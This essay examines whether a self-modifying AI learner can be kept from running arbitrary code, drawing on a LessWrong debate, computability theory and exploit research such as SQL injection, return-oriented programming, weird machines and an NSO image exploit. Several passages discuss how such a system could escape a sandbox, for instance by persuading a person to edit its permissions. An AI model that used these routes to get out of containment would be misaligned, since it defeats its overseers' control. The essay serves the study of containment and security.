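# Can a self-modifying general learner be kept from running arbitrary code?

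## The question and where it comes from

A general learner is a computer system that can acquire procedures for tasks its designers did not foresee. For example, a general learner with no knowledge of chess could work out the rules from a few games, find a way to choose decent moves and keep that method for later. Some of these systems can also change themselves, and many act on the files and machines around them. Their builders want them to invent useful procedures but also want to rule some out, such as copying the system to another computer or deleting the log of its actions. In programming terms, they want to restrict the system from executing arbitrary subroutines. A subroutine is a piece of a program that other pieces can call to do a job.

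Computer security has long dealt with the related problem of running programs that the user did not write and does not entirely trust. The standard tool is the sandbox, which limits what the code inside it can access. People disagree about whether a sandbox can still contain code that learns and keeps writing more code. One short argument concludes that it cannot, at least not by improvised means. Its premises draw on computability theory, the record of computer security and a guess about how minds work, so each needs its own test.

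### A proposal to leave self-modification out

The argument comes from a comment exchange in the early 2010s on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. A commenter asked why anyone would let an AI modify itself at all. A system modifies itself when it changes its own weights (the numbers that training sets inside a neural network), memory, surrounding program or source code, so that it later behaves differently. These changes range from small ones, such as a spam filter adding a sender to its blocklist, to large ones, such as a phone installing a new version of its operating system.

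The commenter worried that an AI that edits itself carelessly will probably break, and that a malicious one can edit away its safety features. They suggested never changing the program and letting the system improve only the data it works on, which could include a database of useful reasoning methods. A gatekeeper would admit a rule such as "if P looks at least 90% likely, estimate Q given P", and reject a rule such as "set the probability of P to zero". The commenter acknowledged that such a system could report its own bugs but not repair them, and that a database of methods might never be flexible enough for a machine to reach superintelligence.

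Someone objected that a sufficiently powerful AI can always write a new program, run it and turn itself off. The proposer replied by comparing the AI to a web page. A page with permission to start new programs on the computer could replace the browser, but nobody needs to grant that permission. A page that can only calculate can at most simulate a browser inside its own window while the real browser keeps running. Some were not reassured, because phishing pages fool people with much cruder imitations and web pages already persuade visitors to install programs. An AI can also get most of what self-modification offers, perhaps more slowly, by simulating a different program and committing itself to do whatever that program would do.

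The proposer then tried to separate the outputs that the AI controls from those that the program around it controls. If a researcher asks for the probability of the Riemann hypothesis (an unproved conjecture in mathematics), the program should read the number directly from the AI's stored beliefs, without letting the AI compose a reply. But another commenter pointed out that an AI that can delete things from its memory can control its beliefs, so the proposer had to add limits on memory to the limits on the program.

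By this stage the fixed program did very little, and nearly everything depended on what the database could hold. A database entry that specifies how a system should reason looks a lot like a program.

### Programs, interpreters and universal machines

A program is a list of instructions precise enough for a machine to follow, much as a recipe is for a cook. An interpreter is anything that reads a string of symbols and acts on it as instructions. In the kitchen that is the cook; in a computer it may be the processor, the runtime of a programming language, a database or a language model. (Programmers often use the word more narrowly, for one type of software.)

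Whether a string counts as code depends on what reads it. In *Code and Data* (2012), the game designer Richard Bartle gives the example of a Java program, which is data to the compiler that translates it and code to the interpreter that runs it. *Treating Data as Code* (2025) describes two layers where data becomes code in an agent that runs on a language model. The weights are data that the computer runs as a program to generate text. That text may also run as code, such as commands or calls to other software.

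The standard mathematical model of a program is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. Picture a clerk with a pencil, an endless strip of squared paper and a card of rules. The clerk looks at one square at a time and keeps one of a finite number of states in mind. For each pair of state and symbol, the card gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the state to adopt next:

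δ(q, s) = (q′, s′, d)

Here q is the current state, s the symbol on the square, q′ and s′ their replacements, and d a move of one square left or right. The clerk continues until the rules lead to a halting state, which may never happen.

Turing also showed that a single machine can do the work of all the others. Write the rule card of any machine M onto the strip as a string ⟨M⟩, put M's input x next to it, and the universal machine U will produce whatever M would have produced:

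U(⟨M⟩, x) = M(x), for every M and every x

A Turing machine U is universal if, given a description ⟨M⟩ of any Turing machine M and an input x, it does what M would do on x, including running forever if M would. Roughly, a pocket calculator lacks this property because it does only the sums its maker built into it, while a laptop has it because it runs whatever program it is given. U is an interpreter, and ⟨M⟩ is code relative to it. A language is Turing-complete when programs in it can describe the working of every Turing machine. The essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* uses this threshold as an analogy for general intelligence, and treats a system that crosses it as qualitatively more capable than one that falls just short. Strictly, no physical computer is universal, because its memory is finite. Any claim that a system can compute anything needs the qualifier "given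 enough time and memory", and concerns only which functions the system can compute.

General learners are harder to define than Turing machines, and the usual example is the human being. A child learns to tie shoelaces and later to do long division, and is presumably born without a dedicated mechanism for either. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts two hypotheses about how this is possible. In the first, evolution equipped the brain with many specialised modules. In the second, the genome supplies a learning mechanism, a rough initial architecture and a small library of simple circuits, and the mind is software that this mechanism builds during a lifetime. The essay acknowledges that such opposed hypotheses are a sign of a young field, which matters here because the case against confinement relies on something like the second.

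### What a sandbox limits

A running program's authority is the set of things it may affect, such as files, network connections, devices and other programs. A torch app on a phone has authority over the lamp, and also over the owner's contacts if the owner gave it permission. A sandbox limits the authority of the code inside it. The most familiar sandbox is the browser tab, where a page's scripts can redraw the page but cannot open the documents folder.

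Confinement is a stronger requirement. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to keep a running program from transmitting information to any program except the one that called it. Suppose a stranger has written a tax calculator. Its user must enter an income to get a tax bill, but does not want anyone else to learn that income. A sandbox that only stops the calculator from deleting files would still let it send the income to someone else.

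*Confinement* (Hook, 2007), a set of university slides on computer security, presents sandboxes and virtual machines (software imitations of a whole computer) as ways to isolate a program in answer to Lampson's problem. The first possible leak it lists is simple. A service with memory can collect a customer's data and return it when the service's owner calls. This requires no malfunction or attack, because the owner is entitled to call the service.

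Containment, the broadest of these terms, covers all the measures that together keep an AI system from having unauthorised effects, including rules about who reads its output. A hospital isolation ward similarly combines sealed rooms with rules about who may enter and what may leave. Containment also makes a system less useful to the people who built it, because it leaves the system fewer ways to affect the world. This loss is smallest for a system that only answers questions.

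### The infeasibility argument

The reply that ended the case for a fixed program, in the eyes of its author, has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Human-like learning requires a system to write procedures that it later uses to think.
2. The representation in which the system writes them is itself a Turing-complete programming language.
3. Whether one of these procedures is safe depends on how it behaves in combination with every other procedure the system will ever write.
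4. No sandbox, even for the easier case of browsers and Java programs, has resisted skilled human attackers without constant patching.

Therefore ad hoc attempts to confine the system's self-written code will fail.

This is the infeasibility argument. The words "ad hoc" limit its scope. Its author allowed that a provable method might succeed, and claimed only that anything less postpones the trouble.

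The argument depends most on the claim about learning, which had the least support in the exchange. The commenter simply asserted that a hand-written program with fixed algorithms and a passive database cannot reach human-level intelligence. If that is false, the original proposal stands and the rest of the argument doesn't apply. But other participants on the forum shared the intuition. One thought that most designs for a general AI work by running thinking processes the system evolved earlier, so switching off self-modification would amount to a lobotomy.

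Procedures that are harmless alone can do harm in combination. If one procedure reads an address book and another sends messages, together they can send a list of private contacts to a stranger. A learner with 100 procedures has 4,950 pairs and about 10^30 possible selections of any size, even before counting the orders in which they could run. Nobody can test all of those one at a time, but a general proof may cover cases that no one has examined individually. The author feared something more exotic, that a procedure many layers down in the system's learned skills might start to act as a separate mind, with goals that differ from its host's. A rule that forbids the system to edit its goals would then protect very little, and the designers would again have to build a box to contain the system.

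The premise about sandboxes generalizes from experience. Human attackers keep finding holes in browsers, so a learner that writes its own code should be even harder to contain. A comment in another LessWrong thread, *we need to revisit ai rewriting its source code*, reaches a similar conclusion more directly. It treats self-modification as a special case of arbitrary code execution, since a system that modifies itself is just running a changed version of its own program. The comment names two ways to do this, renting a computer over the internet or exploiting a security flaw, and adds that long study of how to prevent arbitrary code execution has mainly shown how hard it is.

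Self-modification is not necessarily arbitrary code execution. In computer security, that term means making a host program run instructions that someone else has chosen and its designer did not intend it to run. A system designed to rewrite its own memory is doing what its designers intended when it does so. Another participant in the same thread observed that learning changes the agent too, and that learning is more or less mandatory while deeper self-modification could probably be turned off. The two comments are hard to reconcile, because if all self-modification were a security breach, all learning would be one too.

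The infeasibility argument drew four replies in the original exchange. The first was that a filter could reject invalid changes to the system's knowledge, as a proof checker rejects invalid proofs. The second was that hand-written programs are exploitable too. Attackers have built Turing-complete languages from fragments of standard software libraries, an example of what security researchers call a weird machine. The third was that programmers have already written many sandboxes that work. The fourth was that a program may escape by persuading a person, for instance to edit the file that lists its permissions, which no Java program has done.

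The last two replies can both be true, though they seem to conflict. A sandbox may stop the code inside it from breaking out, while a person outside may still release it. Whether that counts as an escape depends on what the sandbox was for.

### Three things the restriction might forbid

"Restrict from executing arbitrary subroutines" can mean at least three different things, and the exchange slid between them.

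It can mean forbidding the system from ever carrying out certain calculations, whatever happens to the results. An examination board takes this view when it bans calculators that can solve equations symbolically. The board objects to the calculator solving the equation, even if the answer never leaves the screen.

Keeping a learner from running arbitrary code can mean preventing it from taking over its host program, the software that runs it. The learner may compute anything within its allotted space, but it must not make the host program do things that program's designers did not intend. For example, a script on a web page may search for prime numbers, but it may not make the browser run instructions of the script's choosing with the browser's own permissions.

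Keeping a learner from running arbitrary code can also mean forbidding outside effects, so that certain files stay unchanged, certain messages are never sent and certain machines remain out of reach. Similarly, a bank vault that requires two keys stops a clerk with only one from opening it, whatever the clerk is thinking and however well he could plan a robbery.

In practice, these can occur separately. A program can seize control of its host and change nothing outside it if the host has no useful authority. An assistant with permission to send email can do harm by sending one, without any fault in the host program. A system can also compute a forbidden result in full but have no way to communicate it.

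The infeasibility argument shifts between three senses of "running arbitrary code". Its claim that the learner's procedures are Turing-complete is about computation. The history of browsers and Java is largely about attackers taking over host programs. People worry about an AI's self-written code mostly because of the effects it may have outside the system. The replies also address different senses. The proof-checker proposal would restrict which reasoning the system may do at all, whereas the warning about persuasion concerns only effects. The answer may differ for each sense, and an impossibility result about one does not automatically apply to the other two.

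## When data becomes code

The proposal to freeze the program and let only the database grow depends on the designer being able to tell the two apart. But most computers store instructions and data in the same memory and in the same form, and the processor runs whatever part of that memory the current program points to.

### One memory for instructions and numbers

The idea goes back to *On Computable Numbers* (Turing, 1936), which introduced the Turing machine. In that paper, the universal machine has the rules of the machine it simulates on the same tape it uses for its own working. The rules come first, as strings of letters separated by semicolons. A double colon marks their end, and everything after it is a running record of what the simulated machine has done.

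To carry out one step, the universal machine compares the latest entry in the record with each rule until it finds the one that applies. It marks the parts of that rule that give the symbol to write and the direction to move, then uses them to copy out the next entry. The left part of the tape is a program only because the machine uses it this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* stresses that these operations are ordinary, since both the program and its results are sequences of letters to copy, mark, erase and compare.

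Engineers adopted shared memory for more practical reasons. ENIAC, an American computer of the 1940s, took its instructions from cables and switches, so its operators had to rewire it for each new problem. A report on its planned successor, EDVAC, circulated in June 1945 under the name of the mathematician John von Neumann. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on June 30th* quotes the historian Brian Randell, who credits the report with the first documented discussion of the advantages of holding instructions and data in one large internal memory. Von Neumann was tentative, writing only that it was "tempting to treat the entire memory as one organ".

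Haigh, Priestley and Rope (2014), in *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept*, explain the temptation to store programs with data largely by cost. ENIAC's fast writable memory held 200 decimal digits, while its cables, switches and tables held roughly another 7,000 digits' worth of program and data. ENIAC designer Presper Eckert argued in 1946 that a larger and cheaper memory removed any reason to keep the program elsewhere. Sharing one memory also spared the designer from guessing how much room the program and data would each need. Historians still argue about whether Turing influenced von Neumann, but Haigh and colleagues found few references to Turing's theory among the people building computers in the 1940s.

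When instructions and data share memory, a program can write programs. Eckert's partner John Mauchly considered this one of EDVAC's main new features, because one set of instructions could adjust another and save the operator from writing out every variation of a repeated calculation. But von Neumann's design limited this ability. One of the 32 bits in each word of memory marked the word as either instruction or data. A program could overwrite a data word completely, but in an instruction word it could change only the address, the memory location the instruction refers to. For example, it could make a subtraction use a different number, but it could not change the subtraction into another operation.

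Later designs, including the one from von Neumann's own group, dropped this restriction. New machines also gained special instructions for branching and for stepping through tables, so programmers had less need to rewrite instructions and came to regard self-modifying code as bad practice. Yet a computer that never writes code would be of little use. An operating system starts a program by copying it into memory and then running the copy, and a phone receives every app it downloads as data.

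### The same string under different readers

If code is whatever an interpreter acts on as instructions, a downloaded app is data to the network that carries it and code to the phone that runs it, though other cases are harder to classify.

Suppose a library's website lets readers search for books by author. The website puts the name a reader types between quotation marks in a database command. The website only copies the name, as data, but the database interprets the whole command as code and can't tell which parts the reader typed. A search for O'Brien may cause an error because the apostrophe ends the quotation early, leaving "Brien" to be read as code. An attacker could type their own code after the apostrophe. Security researchers call this SQL injection, after the usual database query language.

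The standard cure is to send the command and the name separately. The database settles the structure of the command before the name arrives, so nothing in the name can alter it. The name is now data to the database as well, although not a letter of it has changed. (Language models take their instructions and their reading matter in a single stream of text, so they have no equally clean cure.)

Some document formats are designed to be run as code. PostScript, a format for sending pages to a printer, is a complete programming language with loops and subroutines. A backup program that copies a PostScript file handles it as data, while the printer runs it. The printer's designers meant it to run programs that strangers wrote, so this is not a fault. The danger depends on how much authority the interpreter gives the document. A page that can only put ink on paper can at worst waste ink or keep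 the printer busy forever, but a spreadsheet whose built-in scripts can open other files can do more harm.

The hardest case is a table of numbers that steers a fixed program. For example, a heating controller might have a table of 24 temperatures, one for each hour of the day. The controller acts on these numbers, so by the definition they are code, in a language that can only express how warm the house should be at each hour. Suppose a new version of the controller lets each row specify which row to consult next, depending on a sensor, and lets rows read from and write to a scratch memory. The table still contains only numbers, but it is now a rule card like Turing's, and with enough scratch memory it can describe any computation.

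Asking how much behaviour a string can select is therefore often more useful than asking whether it is code. The 24 temperatures select very little, while the weights of a neural network, which are also just numbers that a fixed program multiplies and adds, can select a great deal. Freezing the program guarantees little by itself, because if the fixed part is a flexible enough interpreter, someone who can write to the table has as much choice of behaviour as someone who can write programs.

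### A program hidden in Minsky's input

In these examples the designer chose which strings the interpreter would read. Input can also become code even when the designer tries to keep the two apart. Johnson (2021), in *Intrinsic Propensity for Vulnerability in Computers?*, looked for the simplest system in which this can happen and found it in a universal Turing machine that Marvin Minsky published in a 1967 textbook. Johnson picked Minsky's version because it is well known and easy to build and explain.

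Minsky's machine divides its tape into four regions.

| Region, from left to right | Contents |
|---|---|
| Simulated tape | The input and working space of the simulated machine, endless to the left, with an M at the position of its head |
| State | The name of the simulated machine's current state |
| Symbol | The symbol under the simulated machine's head |
| Description | The simulated machine's rules, which are its program |

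A Y stands between the simulated tape and the other three regions. The universal machine spends most of its time to the right of this Y. In each cycle it finds the rule that fits the current state and symbol, copies the new state and symbol out of that rule, and records which way to move. Then it crosses the Y to write the new symbol on the simulated tape and shift the M. While it searches and copies, it marks its place by changing 0s and 1s into As and Bs, and it changes them back afterwards.

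Johnson draws the trust boundary around the initial contents of the simulated tape, which correspond to what a user types into an ordinary program. The owner of a computer often does not know who its users are. The rules in the last region belong to the owner, so a user who can make the machine run different rules through the input alone has achieved arbitrary code execution.

Minsky assumed that the input would consist of 0s and 1s. Johnson's input also includes As and Bs, the marks that the universal machine uses to keep its place, and these encode the rules of a second machine. In the first cycle, the head crosses the Y and writes the correct symbol in the correct square. But among the unexpected As and Bs, it runs far to the left of where it should stop, puts the M in the middle of the user's text and ends the cycle on the wrong side of the Y.

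The next cycle therefore starts in the wrong place, and the universal machine looks for its current state and next rule in user-supplied text. The first match is accidental, consisting of the symbol the machine has just written and some filler next to it. The machine then does its usual tidying, changing As and Bs back into 0s and 1s, which turns the disguised rules into proper ones. After two cycles the hidden machine is complete and the head is inside it. The head never crosses the original Y again, because that marker now ends the hidden machine's rules.

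In Johnson's example, the owner's program counts in binary and the hidden one wipes the tape. The counting rules are still intact at the end, but the universal machine no longer reads them. Nearly any other program appears to be equally vulnerable, since the first rule the machine carries out is enough to start the takeover. The NVD, the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, lists the flaw as *CVE-2021-32471*. The entry attributes it to insufficient input validation and includes Johnson's remark that it has no real-world implications.

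This is about as pure a takeover of a host program as one could construct, because the user gains only the choice of program, which was supposed to belong to the owner. The hidden machine cannot compute anything the universal machine could not, and it has no files or network to affect.

The simplest of Johnson's three suggested repairs is to check the input beforehand and reject anything other than 0s and 1s. This is the gatekeeper from the forum proposal, and it works well here because acceptable input is easy to describe. Checking entries in a database of reasoning methods is much harder, because the acceptable entries are themselves procedures.

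Another repair is to remove rules that the machine does not need. Minsky drew 45 rules in his diagram and, to keep it readable, left out the most common kind, in which the machine stays in the same state, leaves the symbol unchanged and keeps moving. This shorthand saved him about 70 arrows, but it also implied roughly 70 further rules that serve no purpose, and Johnson's attack needs nearly 30 of them.

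The last repair would strengthen the boundary by giving the simulated tape its own alphabet. Only 17 of the machine's 184 rules need to use that tape, and only those 17 could read or write the new alphabet. If the head reached the tape under any other rule, the machine would have no instruction to follow. This restricts what each part of the machine can access, so unlike input checking, it doesn't require anyone to foresee what the attacker will write.

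### Why separating memory does not settle it

Ordinary processors have a similar protection. The operating system marks each block of memory as writable or executable, but never both. This protection, known as write-or-execute, is aimed at a classic attack in which a program copies input into a space too small for it, the excess spills into neighbouring memory, and the processor runs instructions contained in the input. Under write-or-execute, the input is in memory that the processor will not execute, so the program crashes instead.

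Write-or-execute stops an attacker from running injected instructions, but not from misusing instructions that are already present. Whenever a program calls a subroutine, it stores in memory the address where it should resume afterwards. That address is data, and the program has to be able to write it. In 2007 the computer scientist Hovav Shacham showed that an attacker who controls a series of these addresses can make the processor run many short fragments of legitimate code in whatever order the attacker chooses. The fragments in a standard software library are enough to form a Turing-complete language.

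This technique is called code reuse, and its best-known form is return-oriented programming. Johnson notes that attackers can almost always use it instead of modifying the program. The natural defence is to check that every jump leads somewhere the designer intended. But some attacks change only ordinary values. Suppose a program keeps a number in memory that records whether the current user is an administrator. Anyone who can alter that number gets an administrator's powers, even though the program makes only jumps its designer intended.

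Such data-only attacks can do much more than alter one number. Hong Hu and colleagues showed in 2016 that an attacker who can repeatedly change the values a loop works on may be able to turn the loop into a computer. The corrupted values serve as a program, which the loop carries out through its routine copying and adding. The loop then works like the advanced heating controller, but nobody designed it to, so it is another weird machine.

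A stricter design would put instructions and data in physically separate memories. Johnson also objects to this design, because the instruction memory must be writable by some route. Otherwise the computer could only ever run one program and would no longer be universal. Attackers may find that route, and he cites a 2008 demonstration on devices with separate memories. Separation also wouldn't protect the library's website, because the database's own instructions read the reader's text and act on it without the text having to enter the instruction memory.

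Write-or-execute amounts to a hardware version of the rule that the program stays fixed while the database may change. It would prevent a learner from writing raw processor instructions and running them directly. But a learner doesn't need to do that if it keeps its procedures as entries for a fixed interpreter. The processor runs only the interpreter, and the entries stay in writable memory, so the learner can run new procedures without breaking the hardware rule. Most programs in scripting languages such as Python run this way.

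### Whether the weakness is intrinsic to computing

Johnson raises the possibility that computers are vulnerable by nature, since input can take over even Minsky's machine, and he considers the usual explanations. Complexity cannot be the whole cause, because Minsky's machine is about as simple as a computer gets. Human carelessness doesn't seem sufficient to him either, since Minsky produced an insecure machine without trying to make it secure or insecure. Shared memory explains some attacks but not SQL injection or code reuse. Johnson suspects the main reason is that unexpected input so often brings out weird machines in ordinary programs.

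Johnson's evidence is a single machine, chosen partly for convenience. Minsky's indifference to security may also matter more than Johnson allows. The unnecessary rules that the attack depends on came from a drawing convention, and a designer who expected hostile input would have had a reason to spell the rules out. The case shows that even a simple machine can have a serious flaw, but because the repairs are easy, it gives little reason to think such flaws are hard to remove.

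Others have argued for a more sweeping conclusion. Spring and Illari (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, reason from computability theory that the supply of undiscovered flaws may be essentially unlimited in practice. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026), in *Vulnerability Abundance*, offer what they describe as a constructive proof that software vulnerabilities are infinite. They wrote a 622-line program called the Vulnerability Factory, which contains 11 flaws of well-known types. Each time it runs, it writes a new module with five more flaws, compiles it and loads it. After k runs the number of flaws is

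V(k) = 11 + 5k

which exceeds any limit if k is large enough. The modules differ in details such as the size of the space that an attacker must overflow. Each is also a separate component that its owner could repair without touching the others. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos argue that every flaw would therefore qualify for its own number in CVE, the standard catalogue of publicly known vulnerabilities. A safer programming language would not change the result, because a program in that language could still write flawed programs in another.

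One objection is that a machine built to produce flaws is not evidence about the flaws that programmers make by accident. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos reply that a proof of existence does not depend on where the flaws came from. That is true, but it also limits what the proof can establish. The same method would produce infinitely many correct programs if, for instance, run number n wrote a program that prints n and stops. Neither result shows whether a particular program has a flaw or whether flawed programs are common.

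They also attribute every module's flaws to the factory, on the grounds that running it causes them. By that reasoning, even a correct compiler would have every flaw of every program compiled with it.

They concede that someone might find and repair every flaw in a particular piece of well-engineered software, and that formal methods, which prove properties of programs mathematically, can rule out specific kinds of flaw in bounded systems. Minsky's machine is small enough to show how such a proof could work. Here, a tape is orderly if the region to the left of the Y contains only 0s, 1s and a single M, and the head is where it should be. The proof would go through the machine's rules and show that a cycle that starts with an orderly tape also ends with one. If the input check is in place, the tape starts orderly, so it would be orderly after every cycle. This would hold for all of the infinitely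 many permitted inputs, without anyone having to test them one by one.

A proof like this holds only under its assumptions. Minsky assumed, for example, that the simulated tape is endless only to the left, so the proof would have to require that the simulated program never moves past the right-hand end. Attackers look for assumptions like this that fail in practice.

Attackers also use only a small share of the flaws that exist. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos report that a US government catalogue of flaws with known exploitation had 1,484 entries at the end of 2025, out of more than 200,000 published vulnerabilities. One reason is the time it takes to develop a working exploit. They cite a study by the research organisation RAND in which the median was 22 days, and add that AI may change this quickly. The low rate offers little reassurance to someone building a sandbox for a capable learner,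 because the learner would need only one exploitable flaw.

The Vulnerability Factory is more like a general learner than like most software, since it keeps writing and running new modules. But all its modules come from one visible template, so a single analysis of the template covers every module it will ever write. A learner that invents procedures for unforeseen tasks has no such template, so its designers can hope to verify only the fixed interpreter that runs those procedures. If the proof succeeds and its assumptions hold, no procedure can take over the interpreter. The procedures can still compute anything the interpreter's language can express and use any authority the interpreter gives them.

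## Computing anything and affecting anything

A learner's procedures could compute anything even inside a proven interpreter. People disagree about how dangerous that is by itself. The essayist Gwern Branwen treats the ability to compute anything as a security risk wherever it appears by accident, while the security researcher Thomas Dullien thinks it has little to do with security.

### Computers nobody meant to build

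In *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, Branwen collects systems that can run any program, although their designers didn't intend this. They include PowerPoint animations, if someone keeps clicking wherever the slide allows, and the monsters in the video game Doom, whose movements through a level can form logic circuits. A single processor instruction that only copies data is also enough to write any program. A version of Doom built from that instruction shows about one frame every seven hours, according to a comment in a 2020 discussion of the essay on Hacker News, a forum for programmers.

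Turing's rule card is only a list of replacements, which helps explain why this happens so often. A system that can repeatedly search for a pattern and replace it is already close to doing the clerk's work. Branwen counts search-and-replace as a warning sign, along with anything that changes according to its neighbours, such as a spreadsheet cell. He concludes that most useful systems become universal unless their designers take care to prevent it.

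He worries that someone who controls a little of the input to such a system can usually turn that control into full universality, giving them an "escape hatch" from a small, predictable system to "one which could do anything".

### Dullien's objection

A program that can compute anything still can't open a file unless the system running it allows it to. One of Branwen's examples, the SVG image format, shows the difference between computing power and access. An SVG image can carry out any computation, though very slowly, and at worst this keeps a computer busy. A failed draft of the SVG standard would also have let images open network connections, so an image could have contacted other machines even if it could compute almost nothing.

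In a 2018 blog post, *Our misuse of "Turing completeness" and "weird machine" is harmful and confusing*, Dullien criticized academic papers that advertised an attack technique by showing it to be Turing-complete. In his words, "Exploitation is about reachable states (and transitions) much more than about computability." He writes that a single instruction that subtracts and then jumps if the result is not zero is enough to make a system Turing-complete. Font renderers and JavaScript, the language of web pages, are Turing-complete too. An attacker wants arithmetic plus the ability to read and write memory at will.

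He also complains that people call any surprising computer a weird machine, even when it works exactly as designed. By that standard, many of the examples in Branwen's catalogue are not weird machines. A PowerPoint presentation that imitates a Turing machine, for example, never leaves the states that PowerPoint's designers allowed. In the Hacker News discussion, Dullien wrote that Branwen had confused the ability to compute any function with the ability to drive a program into states it should never reach.

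Branwen's wording at the time invited this. The forum quoted the essay as warning that an inserted program could "interfere with or take over its host", a claim that does not follow from universality. The current version lacks that clause and makes a narrower argument.

### What a hidden computer is good for

Branwen's best argument is that many flaws would be useless, or nearly so, to an attacker who had to fix every step in advance without seeing the state of the system. But an attacker who can insert a program can have it inspect the system and work out the next step as it runs, and so succeed every time.

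An attack on iPhones shows how much this can help. Researchers attribute it to NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company. The attack arrived as an image in a message and exploited a flaw in the software that decodes JBIG2, an image compression format. JBIG2 has no scripting language, but its commands can combine parts of an image by simple logical operations. According to Google's security researchers, quoted in SecurityWeek, the flaw let these operations work on any memory, so the attackers used more than 70,000 commands to build a small computer inside the decoder. It had registers and a 64-bit adder, and the attackers used it to search memory and do arithmetic.

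Both sides can cite this case as support. The hidden computer did what Branwen describes, since it examined its surroundings before acting. But the logical operations were harmless until the flaw let them reach memory outside the image, as Dullien would expect. The hidden computer also did not give the attackers control of the phone, because the decoder ran in a sandbox. Beer and Groß (2022) describe a separate stage of the attack for escaping the sandbox, which used only logic bugs. These are mistakes in what a program permits, not in how it handles memory.

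An attack also doesn't always need a hidden computer. A Google researcher examining another NSO attack that used an image expected to find a second computer built from the features of the format. That guess was "completely wrong", according to Google Project Zero's *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (2025).

Some forum readers defended Branwen on practical grounds. On Hacker News, one said that a program hidden inside another often already has access to the host program's memory, including private data and whatever the host is about to send over the network, so an attacker needs nothing more. The commenter added that many programs have network access they don't need because their makers want usage statistics and advertising revenue. This is a good reason to worry about hidden programs, but the danger depends on the host's authority. If the host has no secrets and no network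 access, a program hidden inside it can't leak anything that way.

Computation can occasionally have effects beyond its result. In a hardware fault known as Rowhammer, certain patterns of memory access flip bits in neighbouring memory cells, and researchers have triggered it from JavaScript. Such a script only calculates, so the browser has no request to refuse, but the calculation changes memory in a way that the mathematical model of the machine leaves out.

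### Two definitions of a weird machine

Specifying which states a program should never reach requires a description of the program its designer had in mind. Dullien calls this the intended finite-state machine in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017). It has a limited number of states, and each input moves it from one state to another. The real program is an attempt to imitate this machine on a general-purpose computer.

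The computer has far more states than the intended machine, and Dullien sorts them into three groups. Each sane state represents a state of the intended machine. Transitory states occur between one sane state and the next, and always lead to the next one. All other states are weird states, which have no meaning in the design.

A lift works in a similar way. Its designer plans for states such as "second floor, doors open", and the lift passes between floors as it moves from one state to another. If a fault leaves it halfway between two floors with the doors open, it is in a state the design doesn't include. The buttons still work, but pressing "up" now moves an open lift to another place between floors, so the person pressing them is in effect operating a different machine from the one that was designed.

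Dullien describes a weird machine as the result of a program's ordinary operations acting on weird states. The attacker's inputs are the weird machine's instructions, and an exploit is a program for it that breaks a security property of the intended machine. Dullien adds that the programmer and the attacker are programming the same computer, but each regards what they control as the program and the rest as data. The programmer therefore sees code acting on the input, while the attacker sees the input acting on the contents of memory.

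This definition is hard to apply because the intended machine usually exists only in the designer's head. *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (Paykin, Mertens and colleagues, 2019) replaces the intended machine with the source program, which a programmer writes in a language such as Java and a compiler translates into a target language that the computer runs. The source program defines what should be possible, so a weird machine is whatever the translated program can do that the source program cannot.

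Call the vulnerable piece of source code V and its translation V↓. A context is everything around the code that interacts with it, such as other software or a user typing. Then

Exploit(V) = { A : there is no C such that B(C[V]) ↦ B(A[V↓]) }

Here A is an attacker's context in the target language, C is any context in the source language, square brackets connect a context to the code, and B gives the behaviour of the result. The arrow ↦ means that the left behaviour corresponds to the right one. A is an exploit if no source-level context could make V behave the way A makes its translation behave. The weird machine of V is the set of behaviours that exploits produce.

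Paykin and colleagues illustrate this with a database query. The source program takes a user's number, which must be an integer, and returns that user's record. The translation accepts text as input and builds the query as text.

If someone types 17, the translated program returns the record of user 17, as the source program would if it received the integer 17. A matching C exists, so this input is not an exploit. If the typed text instead adds a condition that is true of every record, the translated program returns the whole table. The source program returns at most one user's record for any integer, so there is no matching C. This input is therefore an exploit, and returning the whole table is part of the weird machine's behavior.

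This is what happens in the injection attack on the library's website. Sending the command and the name separately prevents that attack because the translation then accepts only inputs that the source program could have received.

Weird machines in this sense can be very weak. In another of the paper's examples, a source program outputs a number x in a language that has only natural numbers. The target language also has negative numbers, so an attacker can make the translation output −5. This program's weird machine consists only of the negative numbers and cannot compute at all. If the programmer adds a check that outputs 0 whenever x is negative, the weird machine becomes empty.

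The definitions disagree about some cases. If a program enters a weird state but behaves exactly as some source program could have, Paykin and colleagues do not count it as an exploit. They do count a jump between two sane states that the design does not connect, even though no weird state is involved. Their definition is based only on behaviour, which is easier to observe, but it depends heavily on what the source language guarantees. If the source language guarantees unlimited memory, merely running out of memory counts as an exploit. Storing users' passwords unprotected does not count as one if the source program does it too.

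### A program that survives a flipped bit

Security researchers have often been wrong about which flaws attackers can use. Dullien recalls several flaws that attackers exploited after experts had dismissed them. But he also shows that a programmer can sometimes prove a program safe even after an attacker has corrupted its memory.

His example is a small server that stores secrets. A user sends a password and a secret, both nonzero 32-bit numbers. If the password is new, the server stores the pair, up to a limit of 5,000. If the server already has that password, it prints the stored secret and deletes the pair. The security property is that nobody can do better than guess. An attacker may interact with the server both before and after a defender stores a random pair, and must satisfy

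P(server prints the defender's secret) ≤ n / 2³²

where n is the number of the attacker's interactions. Each guess therefore has a chance of about one in 4.3 billion.

After the defender has stored the pair, the attacker may also halt the server once, at any moment, flip any one bit of its memory and let it continue. The only bits they can't flip are those in the seven memory cells that stand for the processor's registers. Real attackers can rarely choose the bit and moment so freely, so protection against this attacker would also hold against weaker ones.

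Dullien wrote two versions of the server. The efficient version keeps its pairs in a linked list, where each entry also holds the address of the next. The plain version keeps them in a fixed row of 5,000 slots and searches the row from the start each time.

An attacker can defeat the linked list by flipping one bit in an address, so that the server starts reading an entry one cell too late. The server then treats one of the attacker's own secrets as a password, accepts it and deletes what it treats as the entry. The deletion overwrites the defender's password with an address that the attacker can predict. The attacker submits that address as the password and receives the defender's secret.

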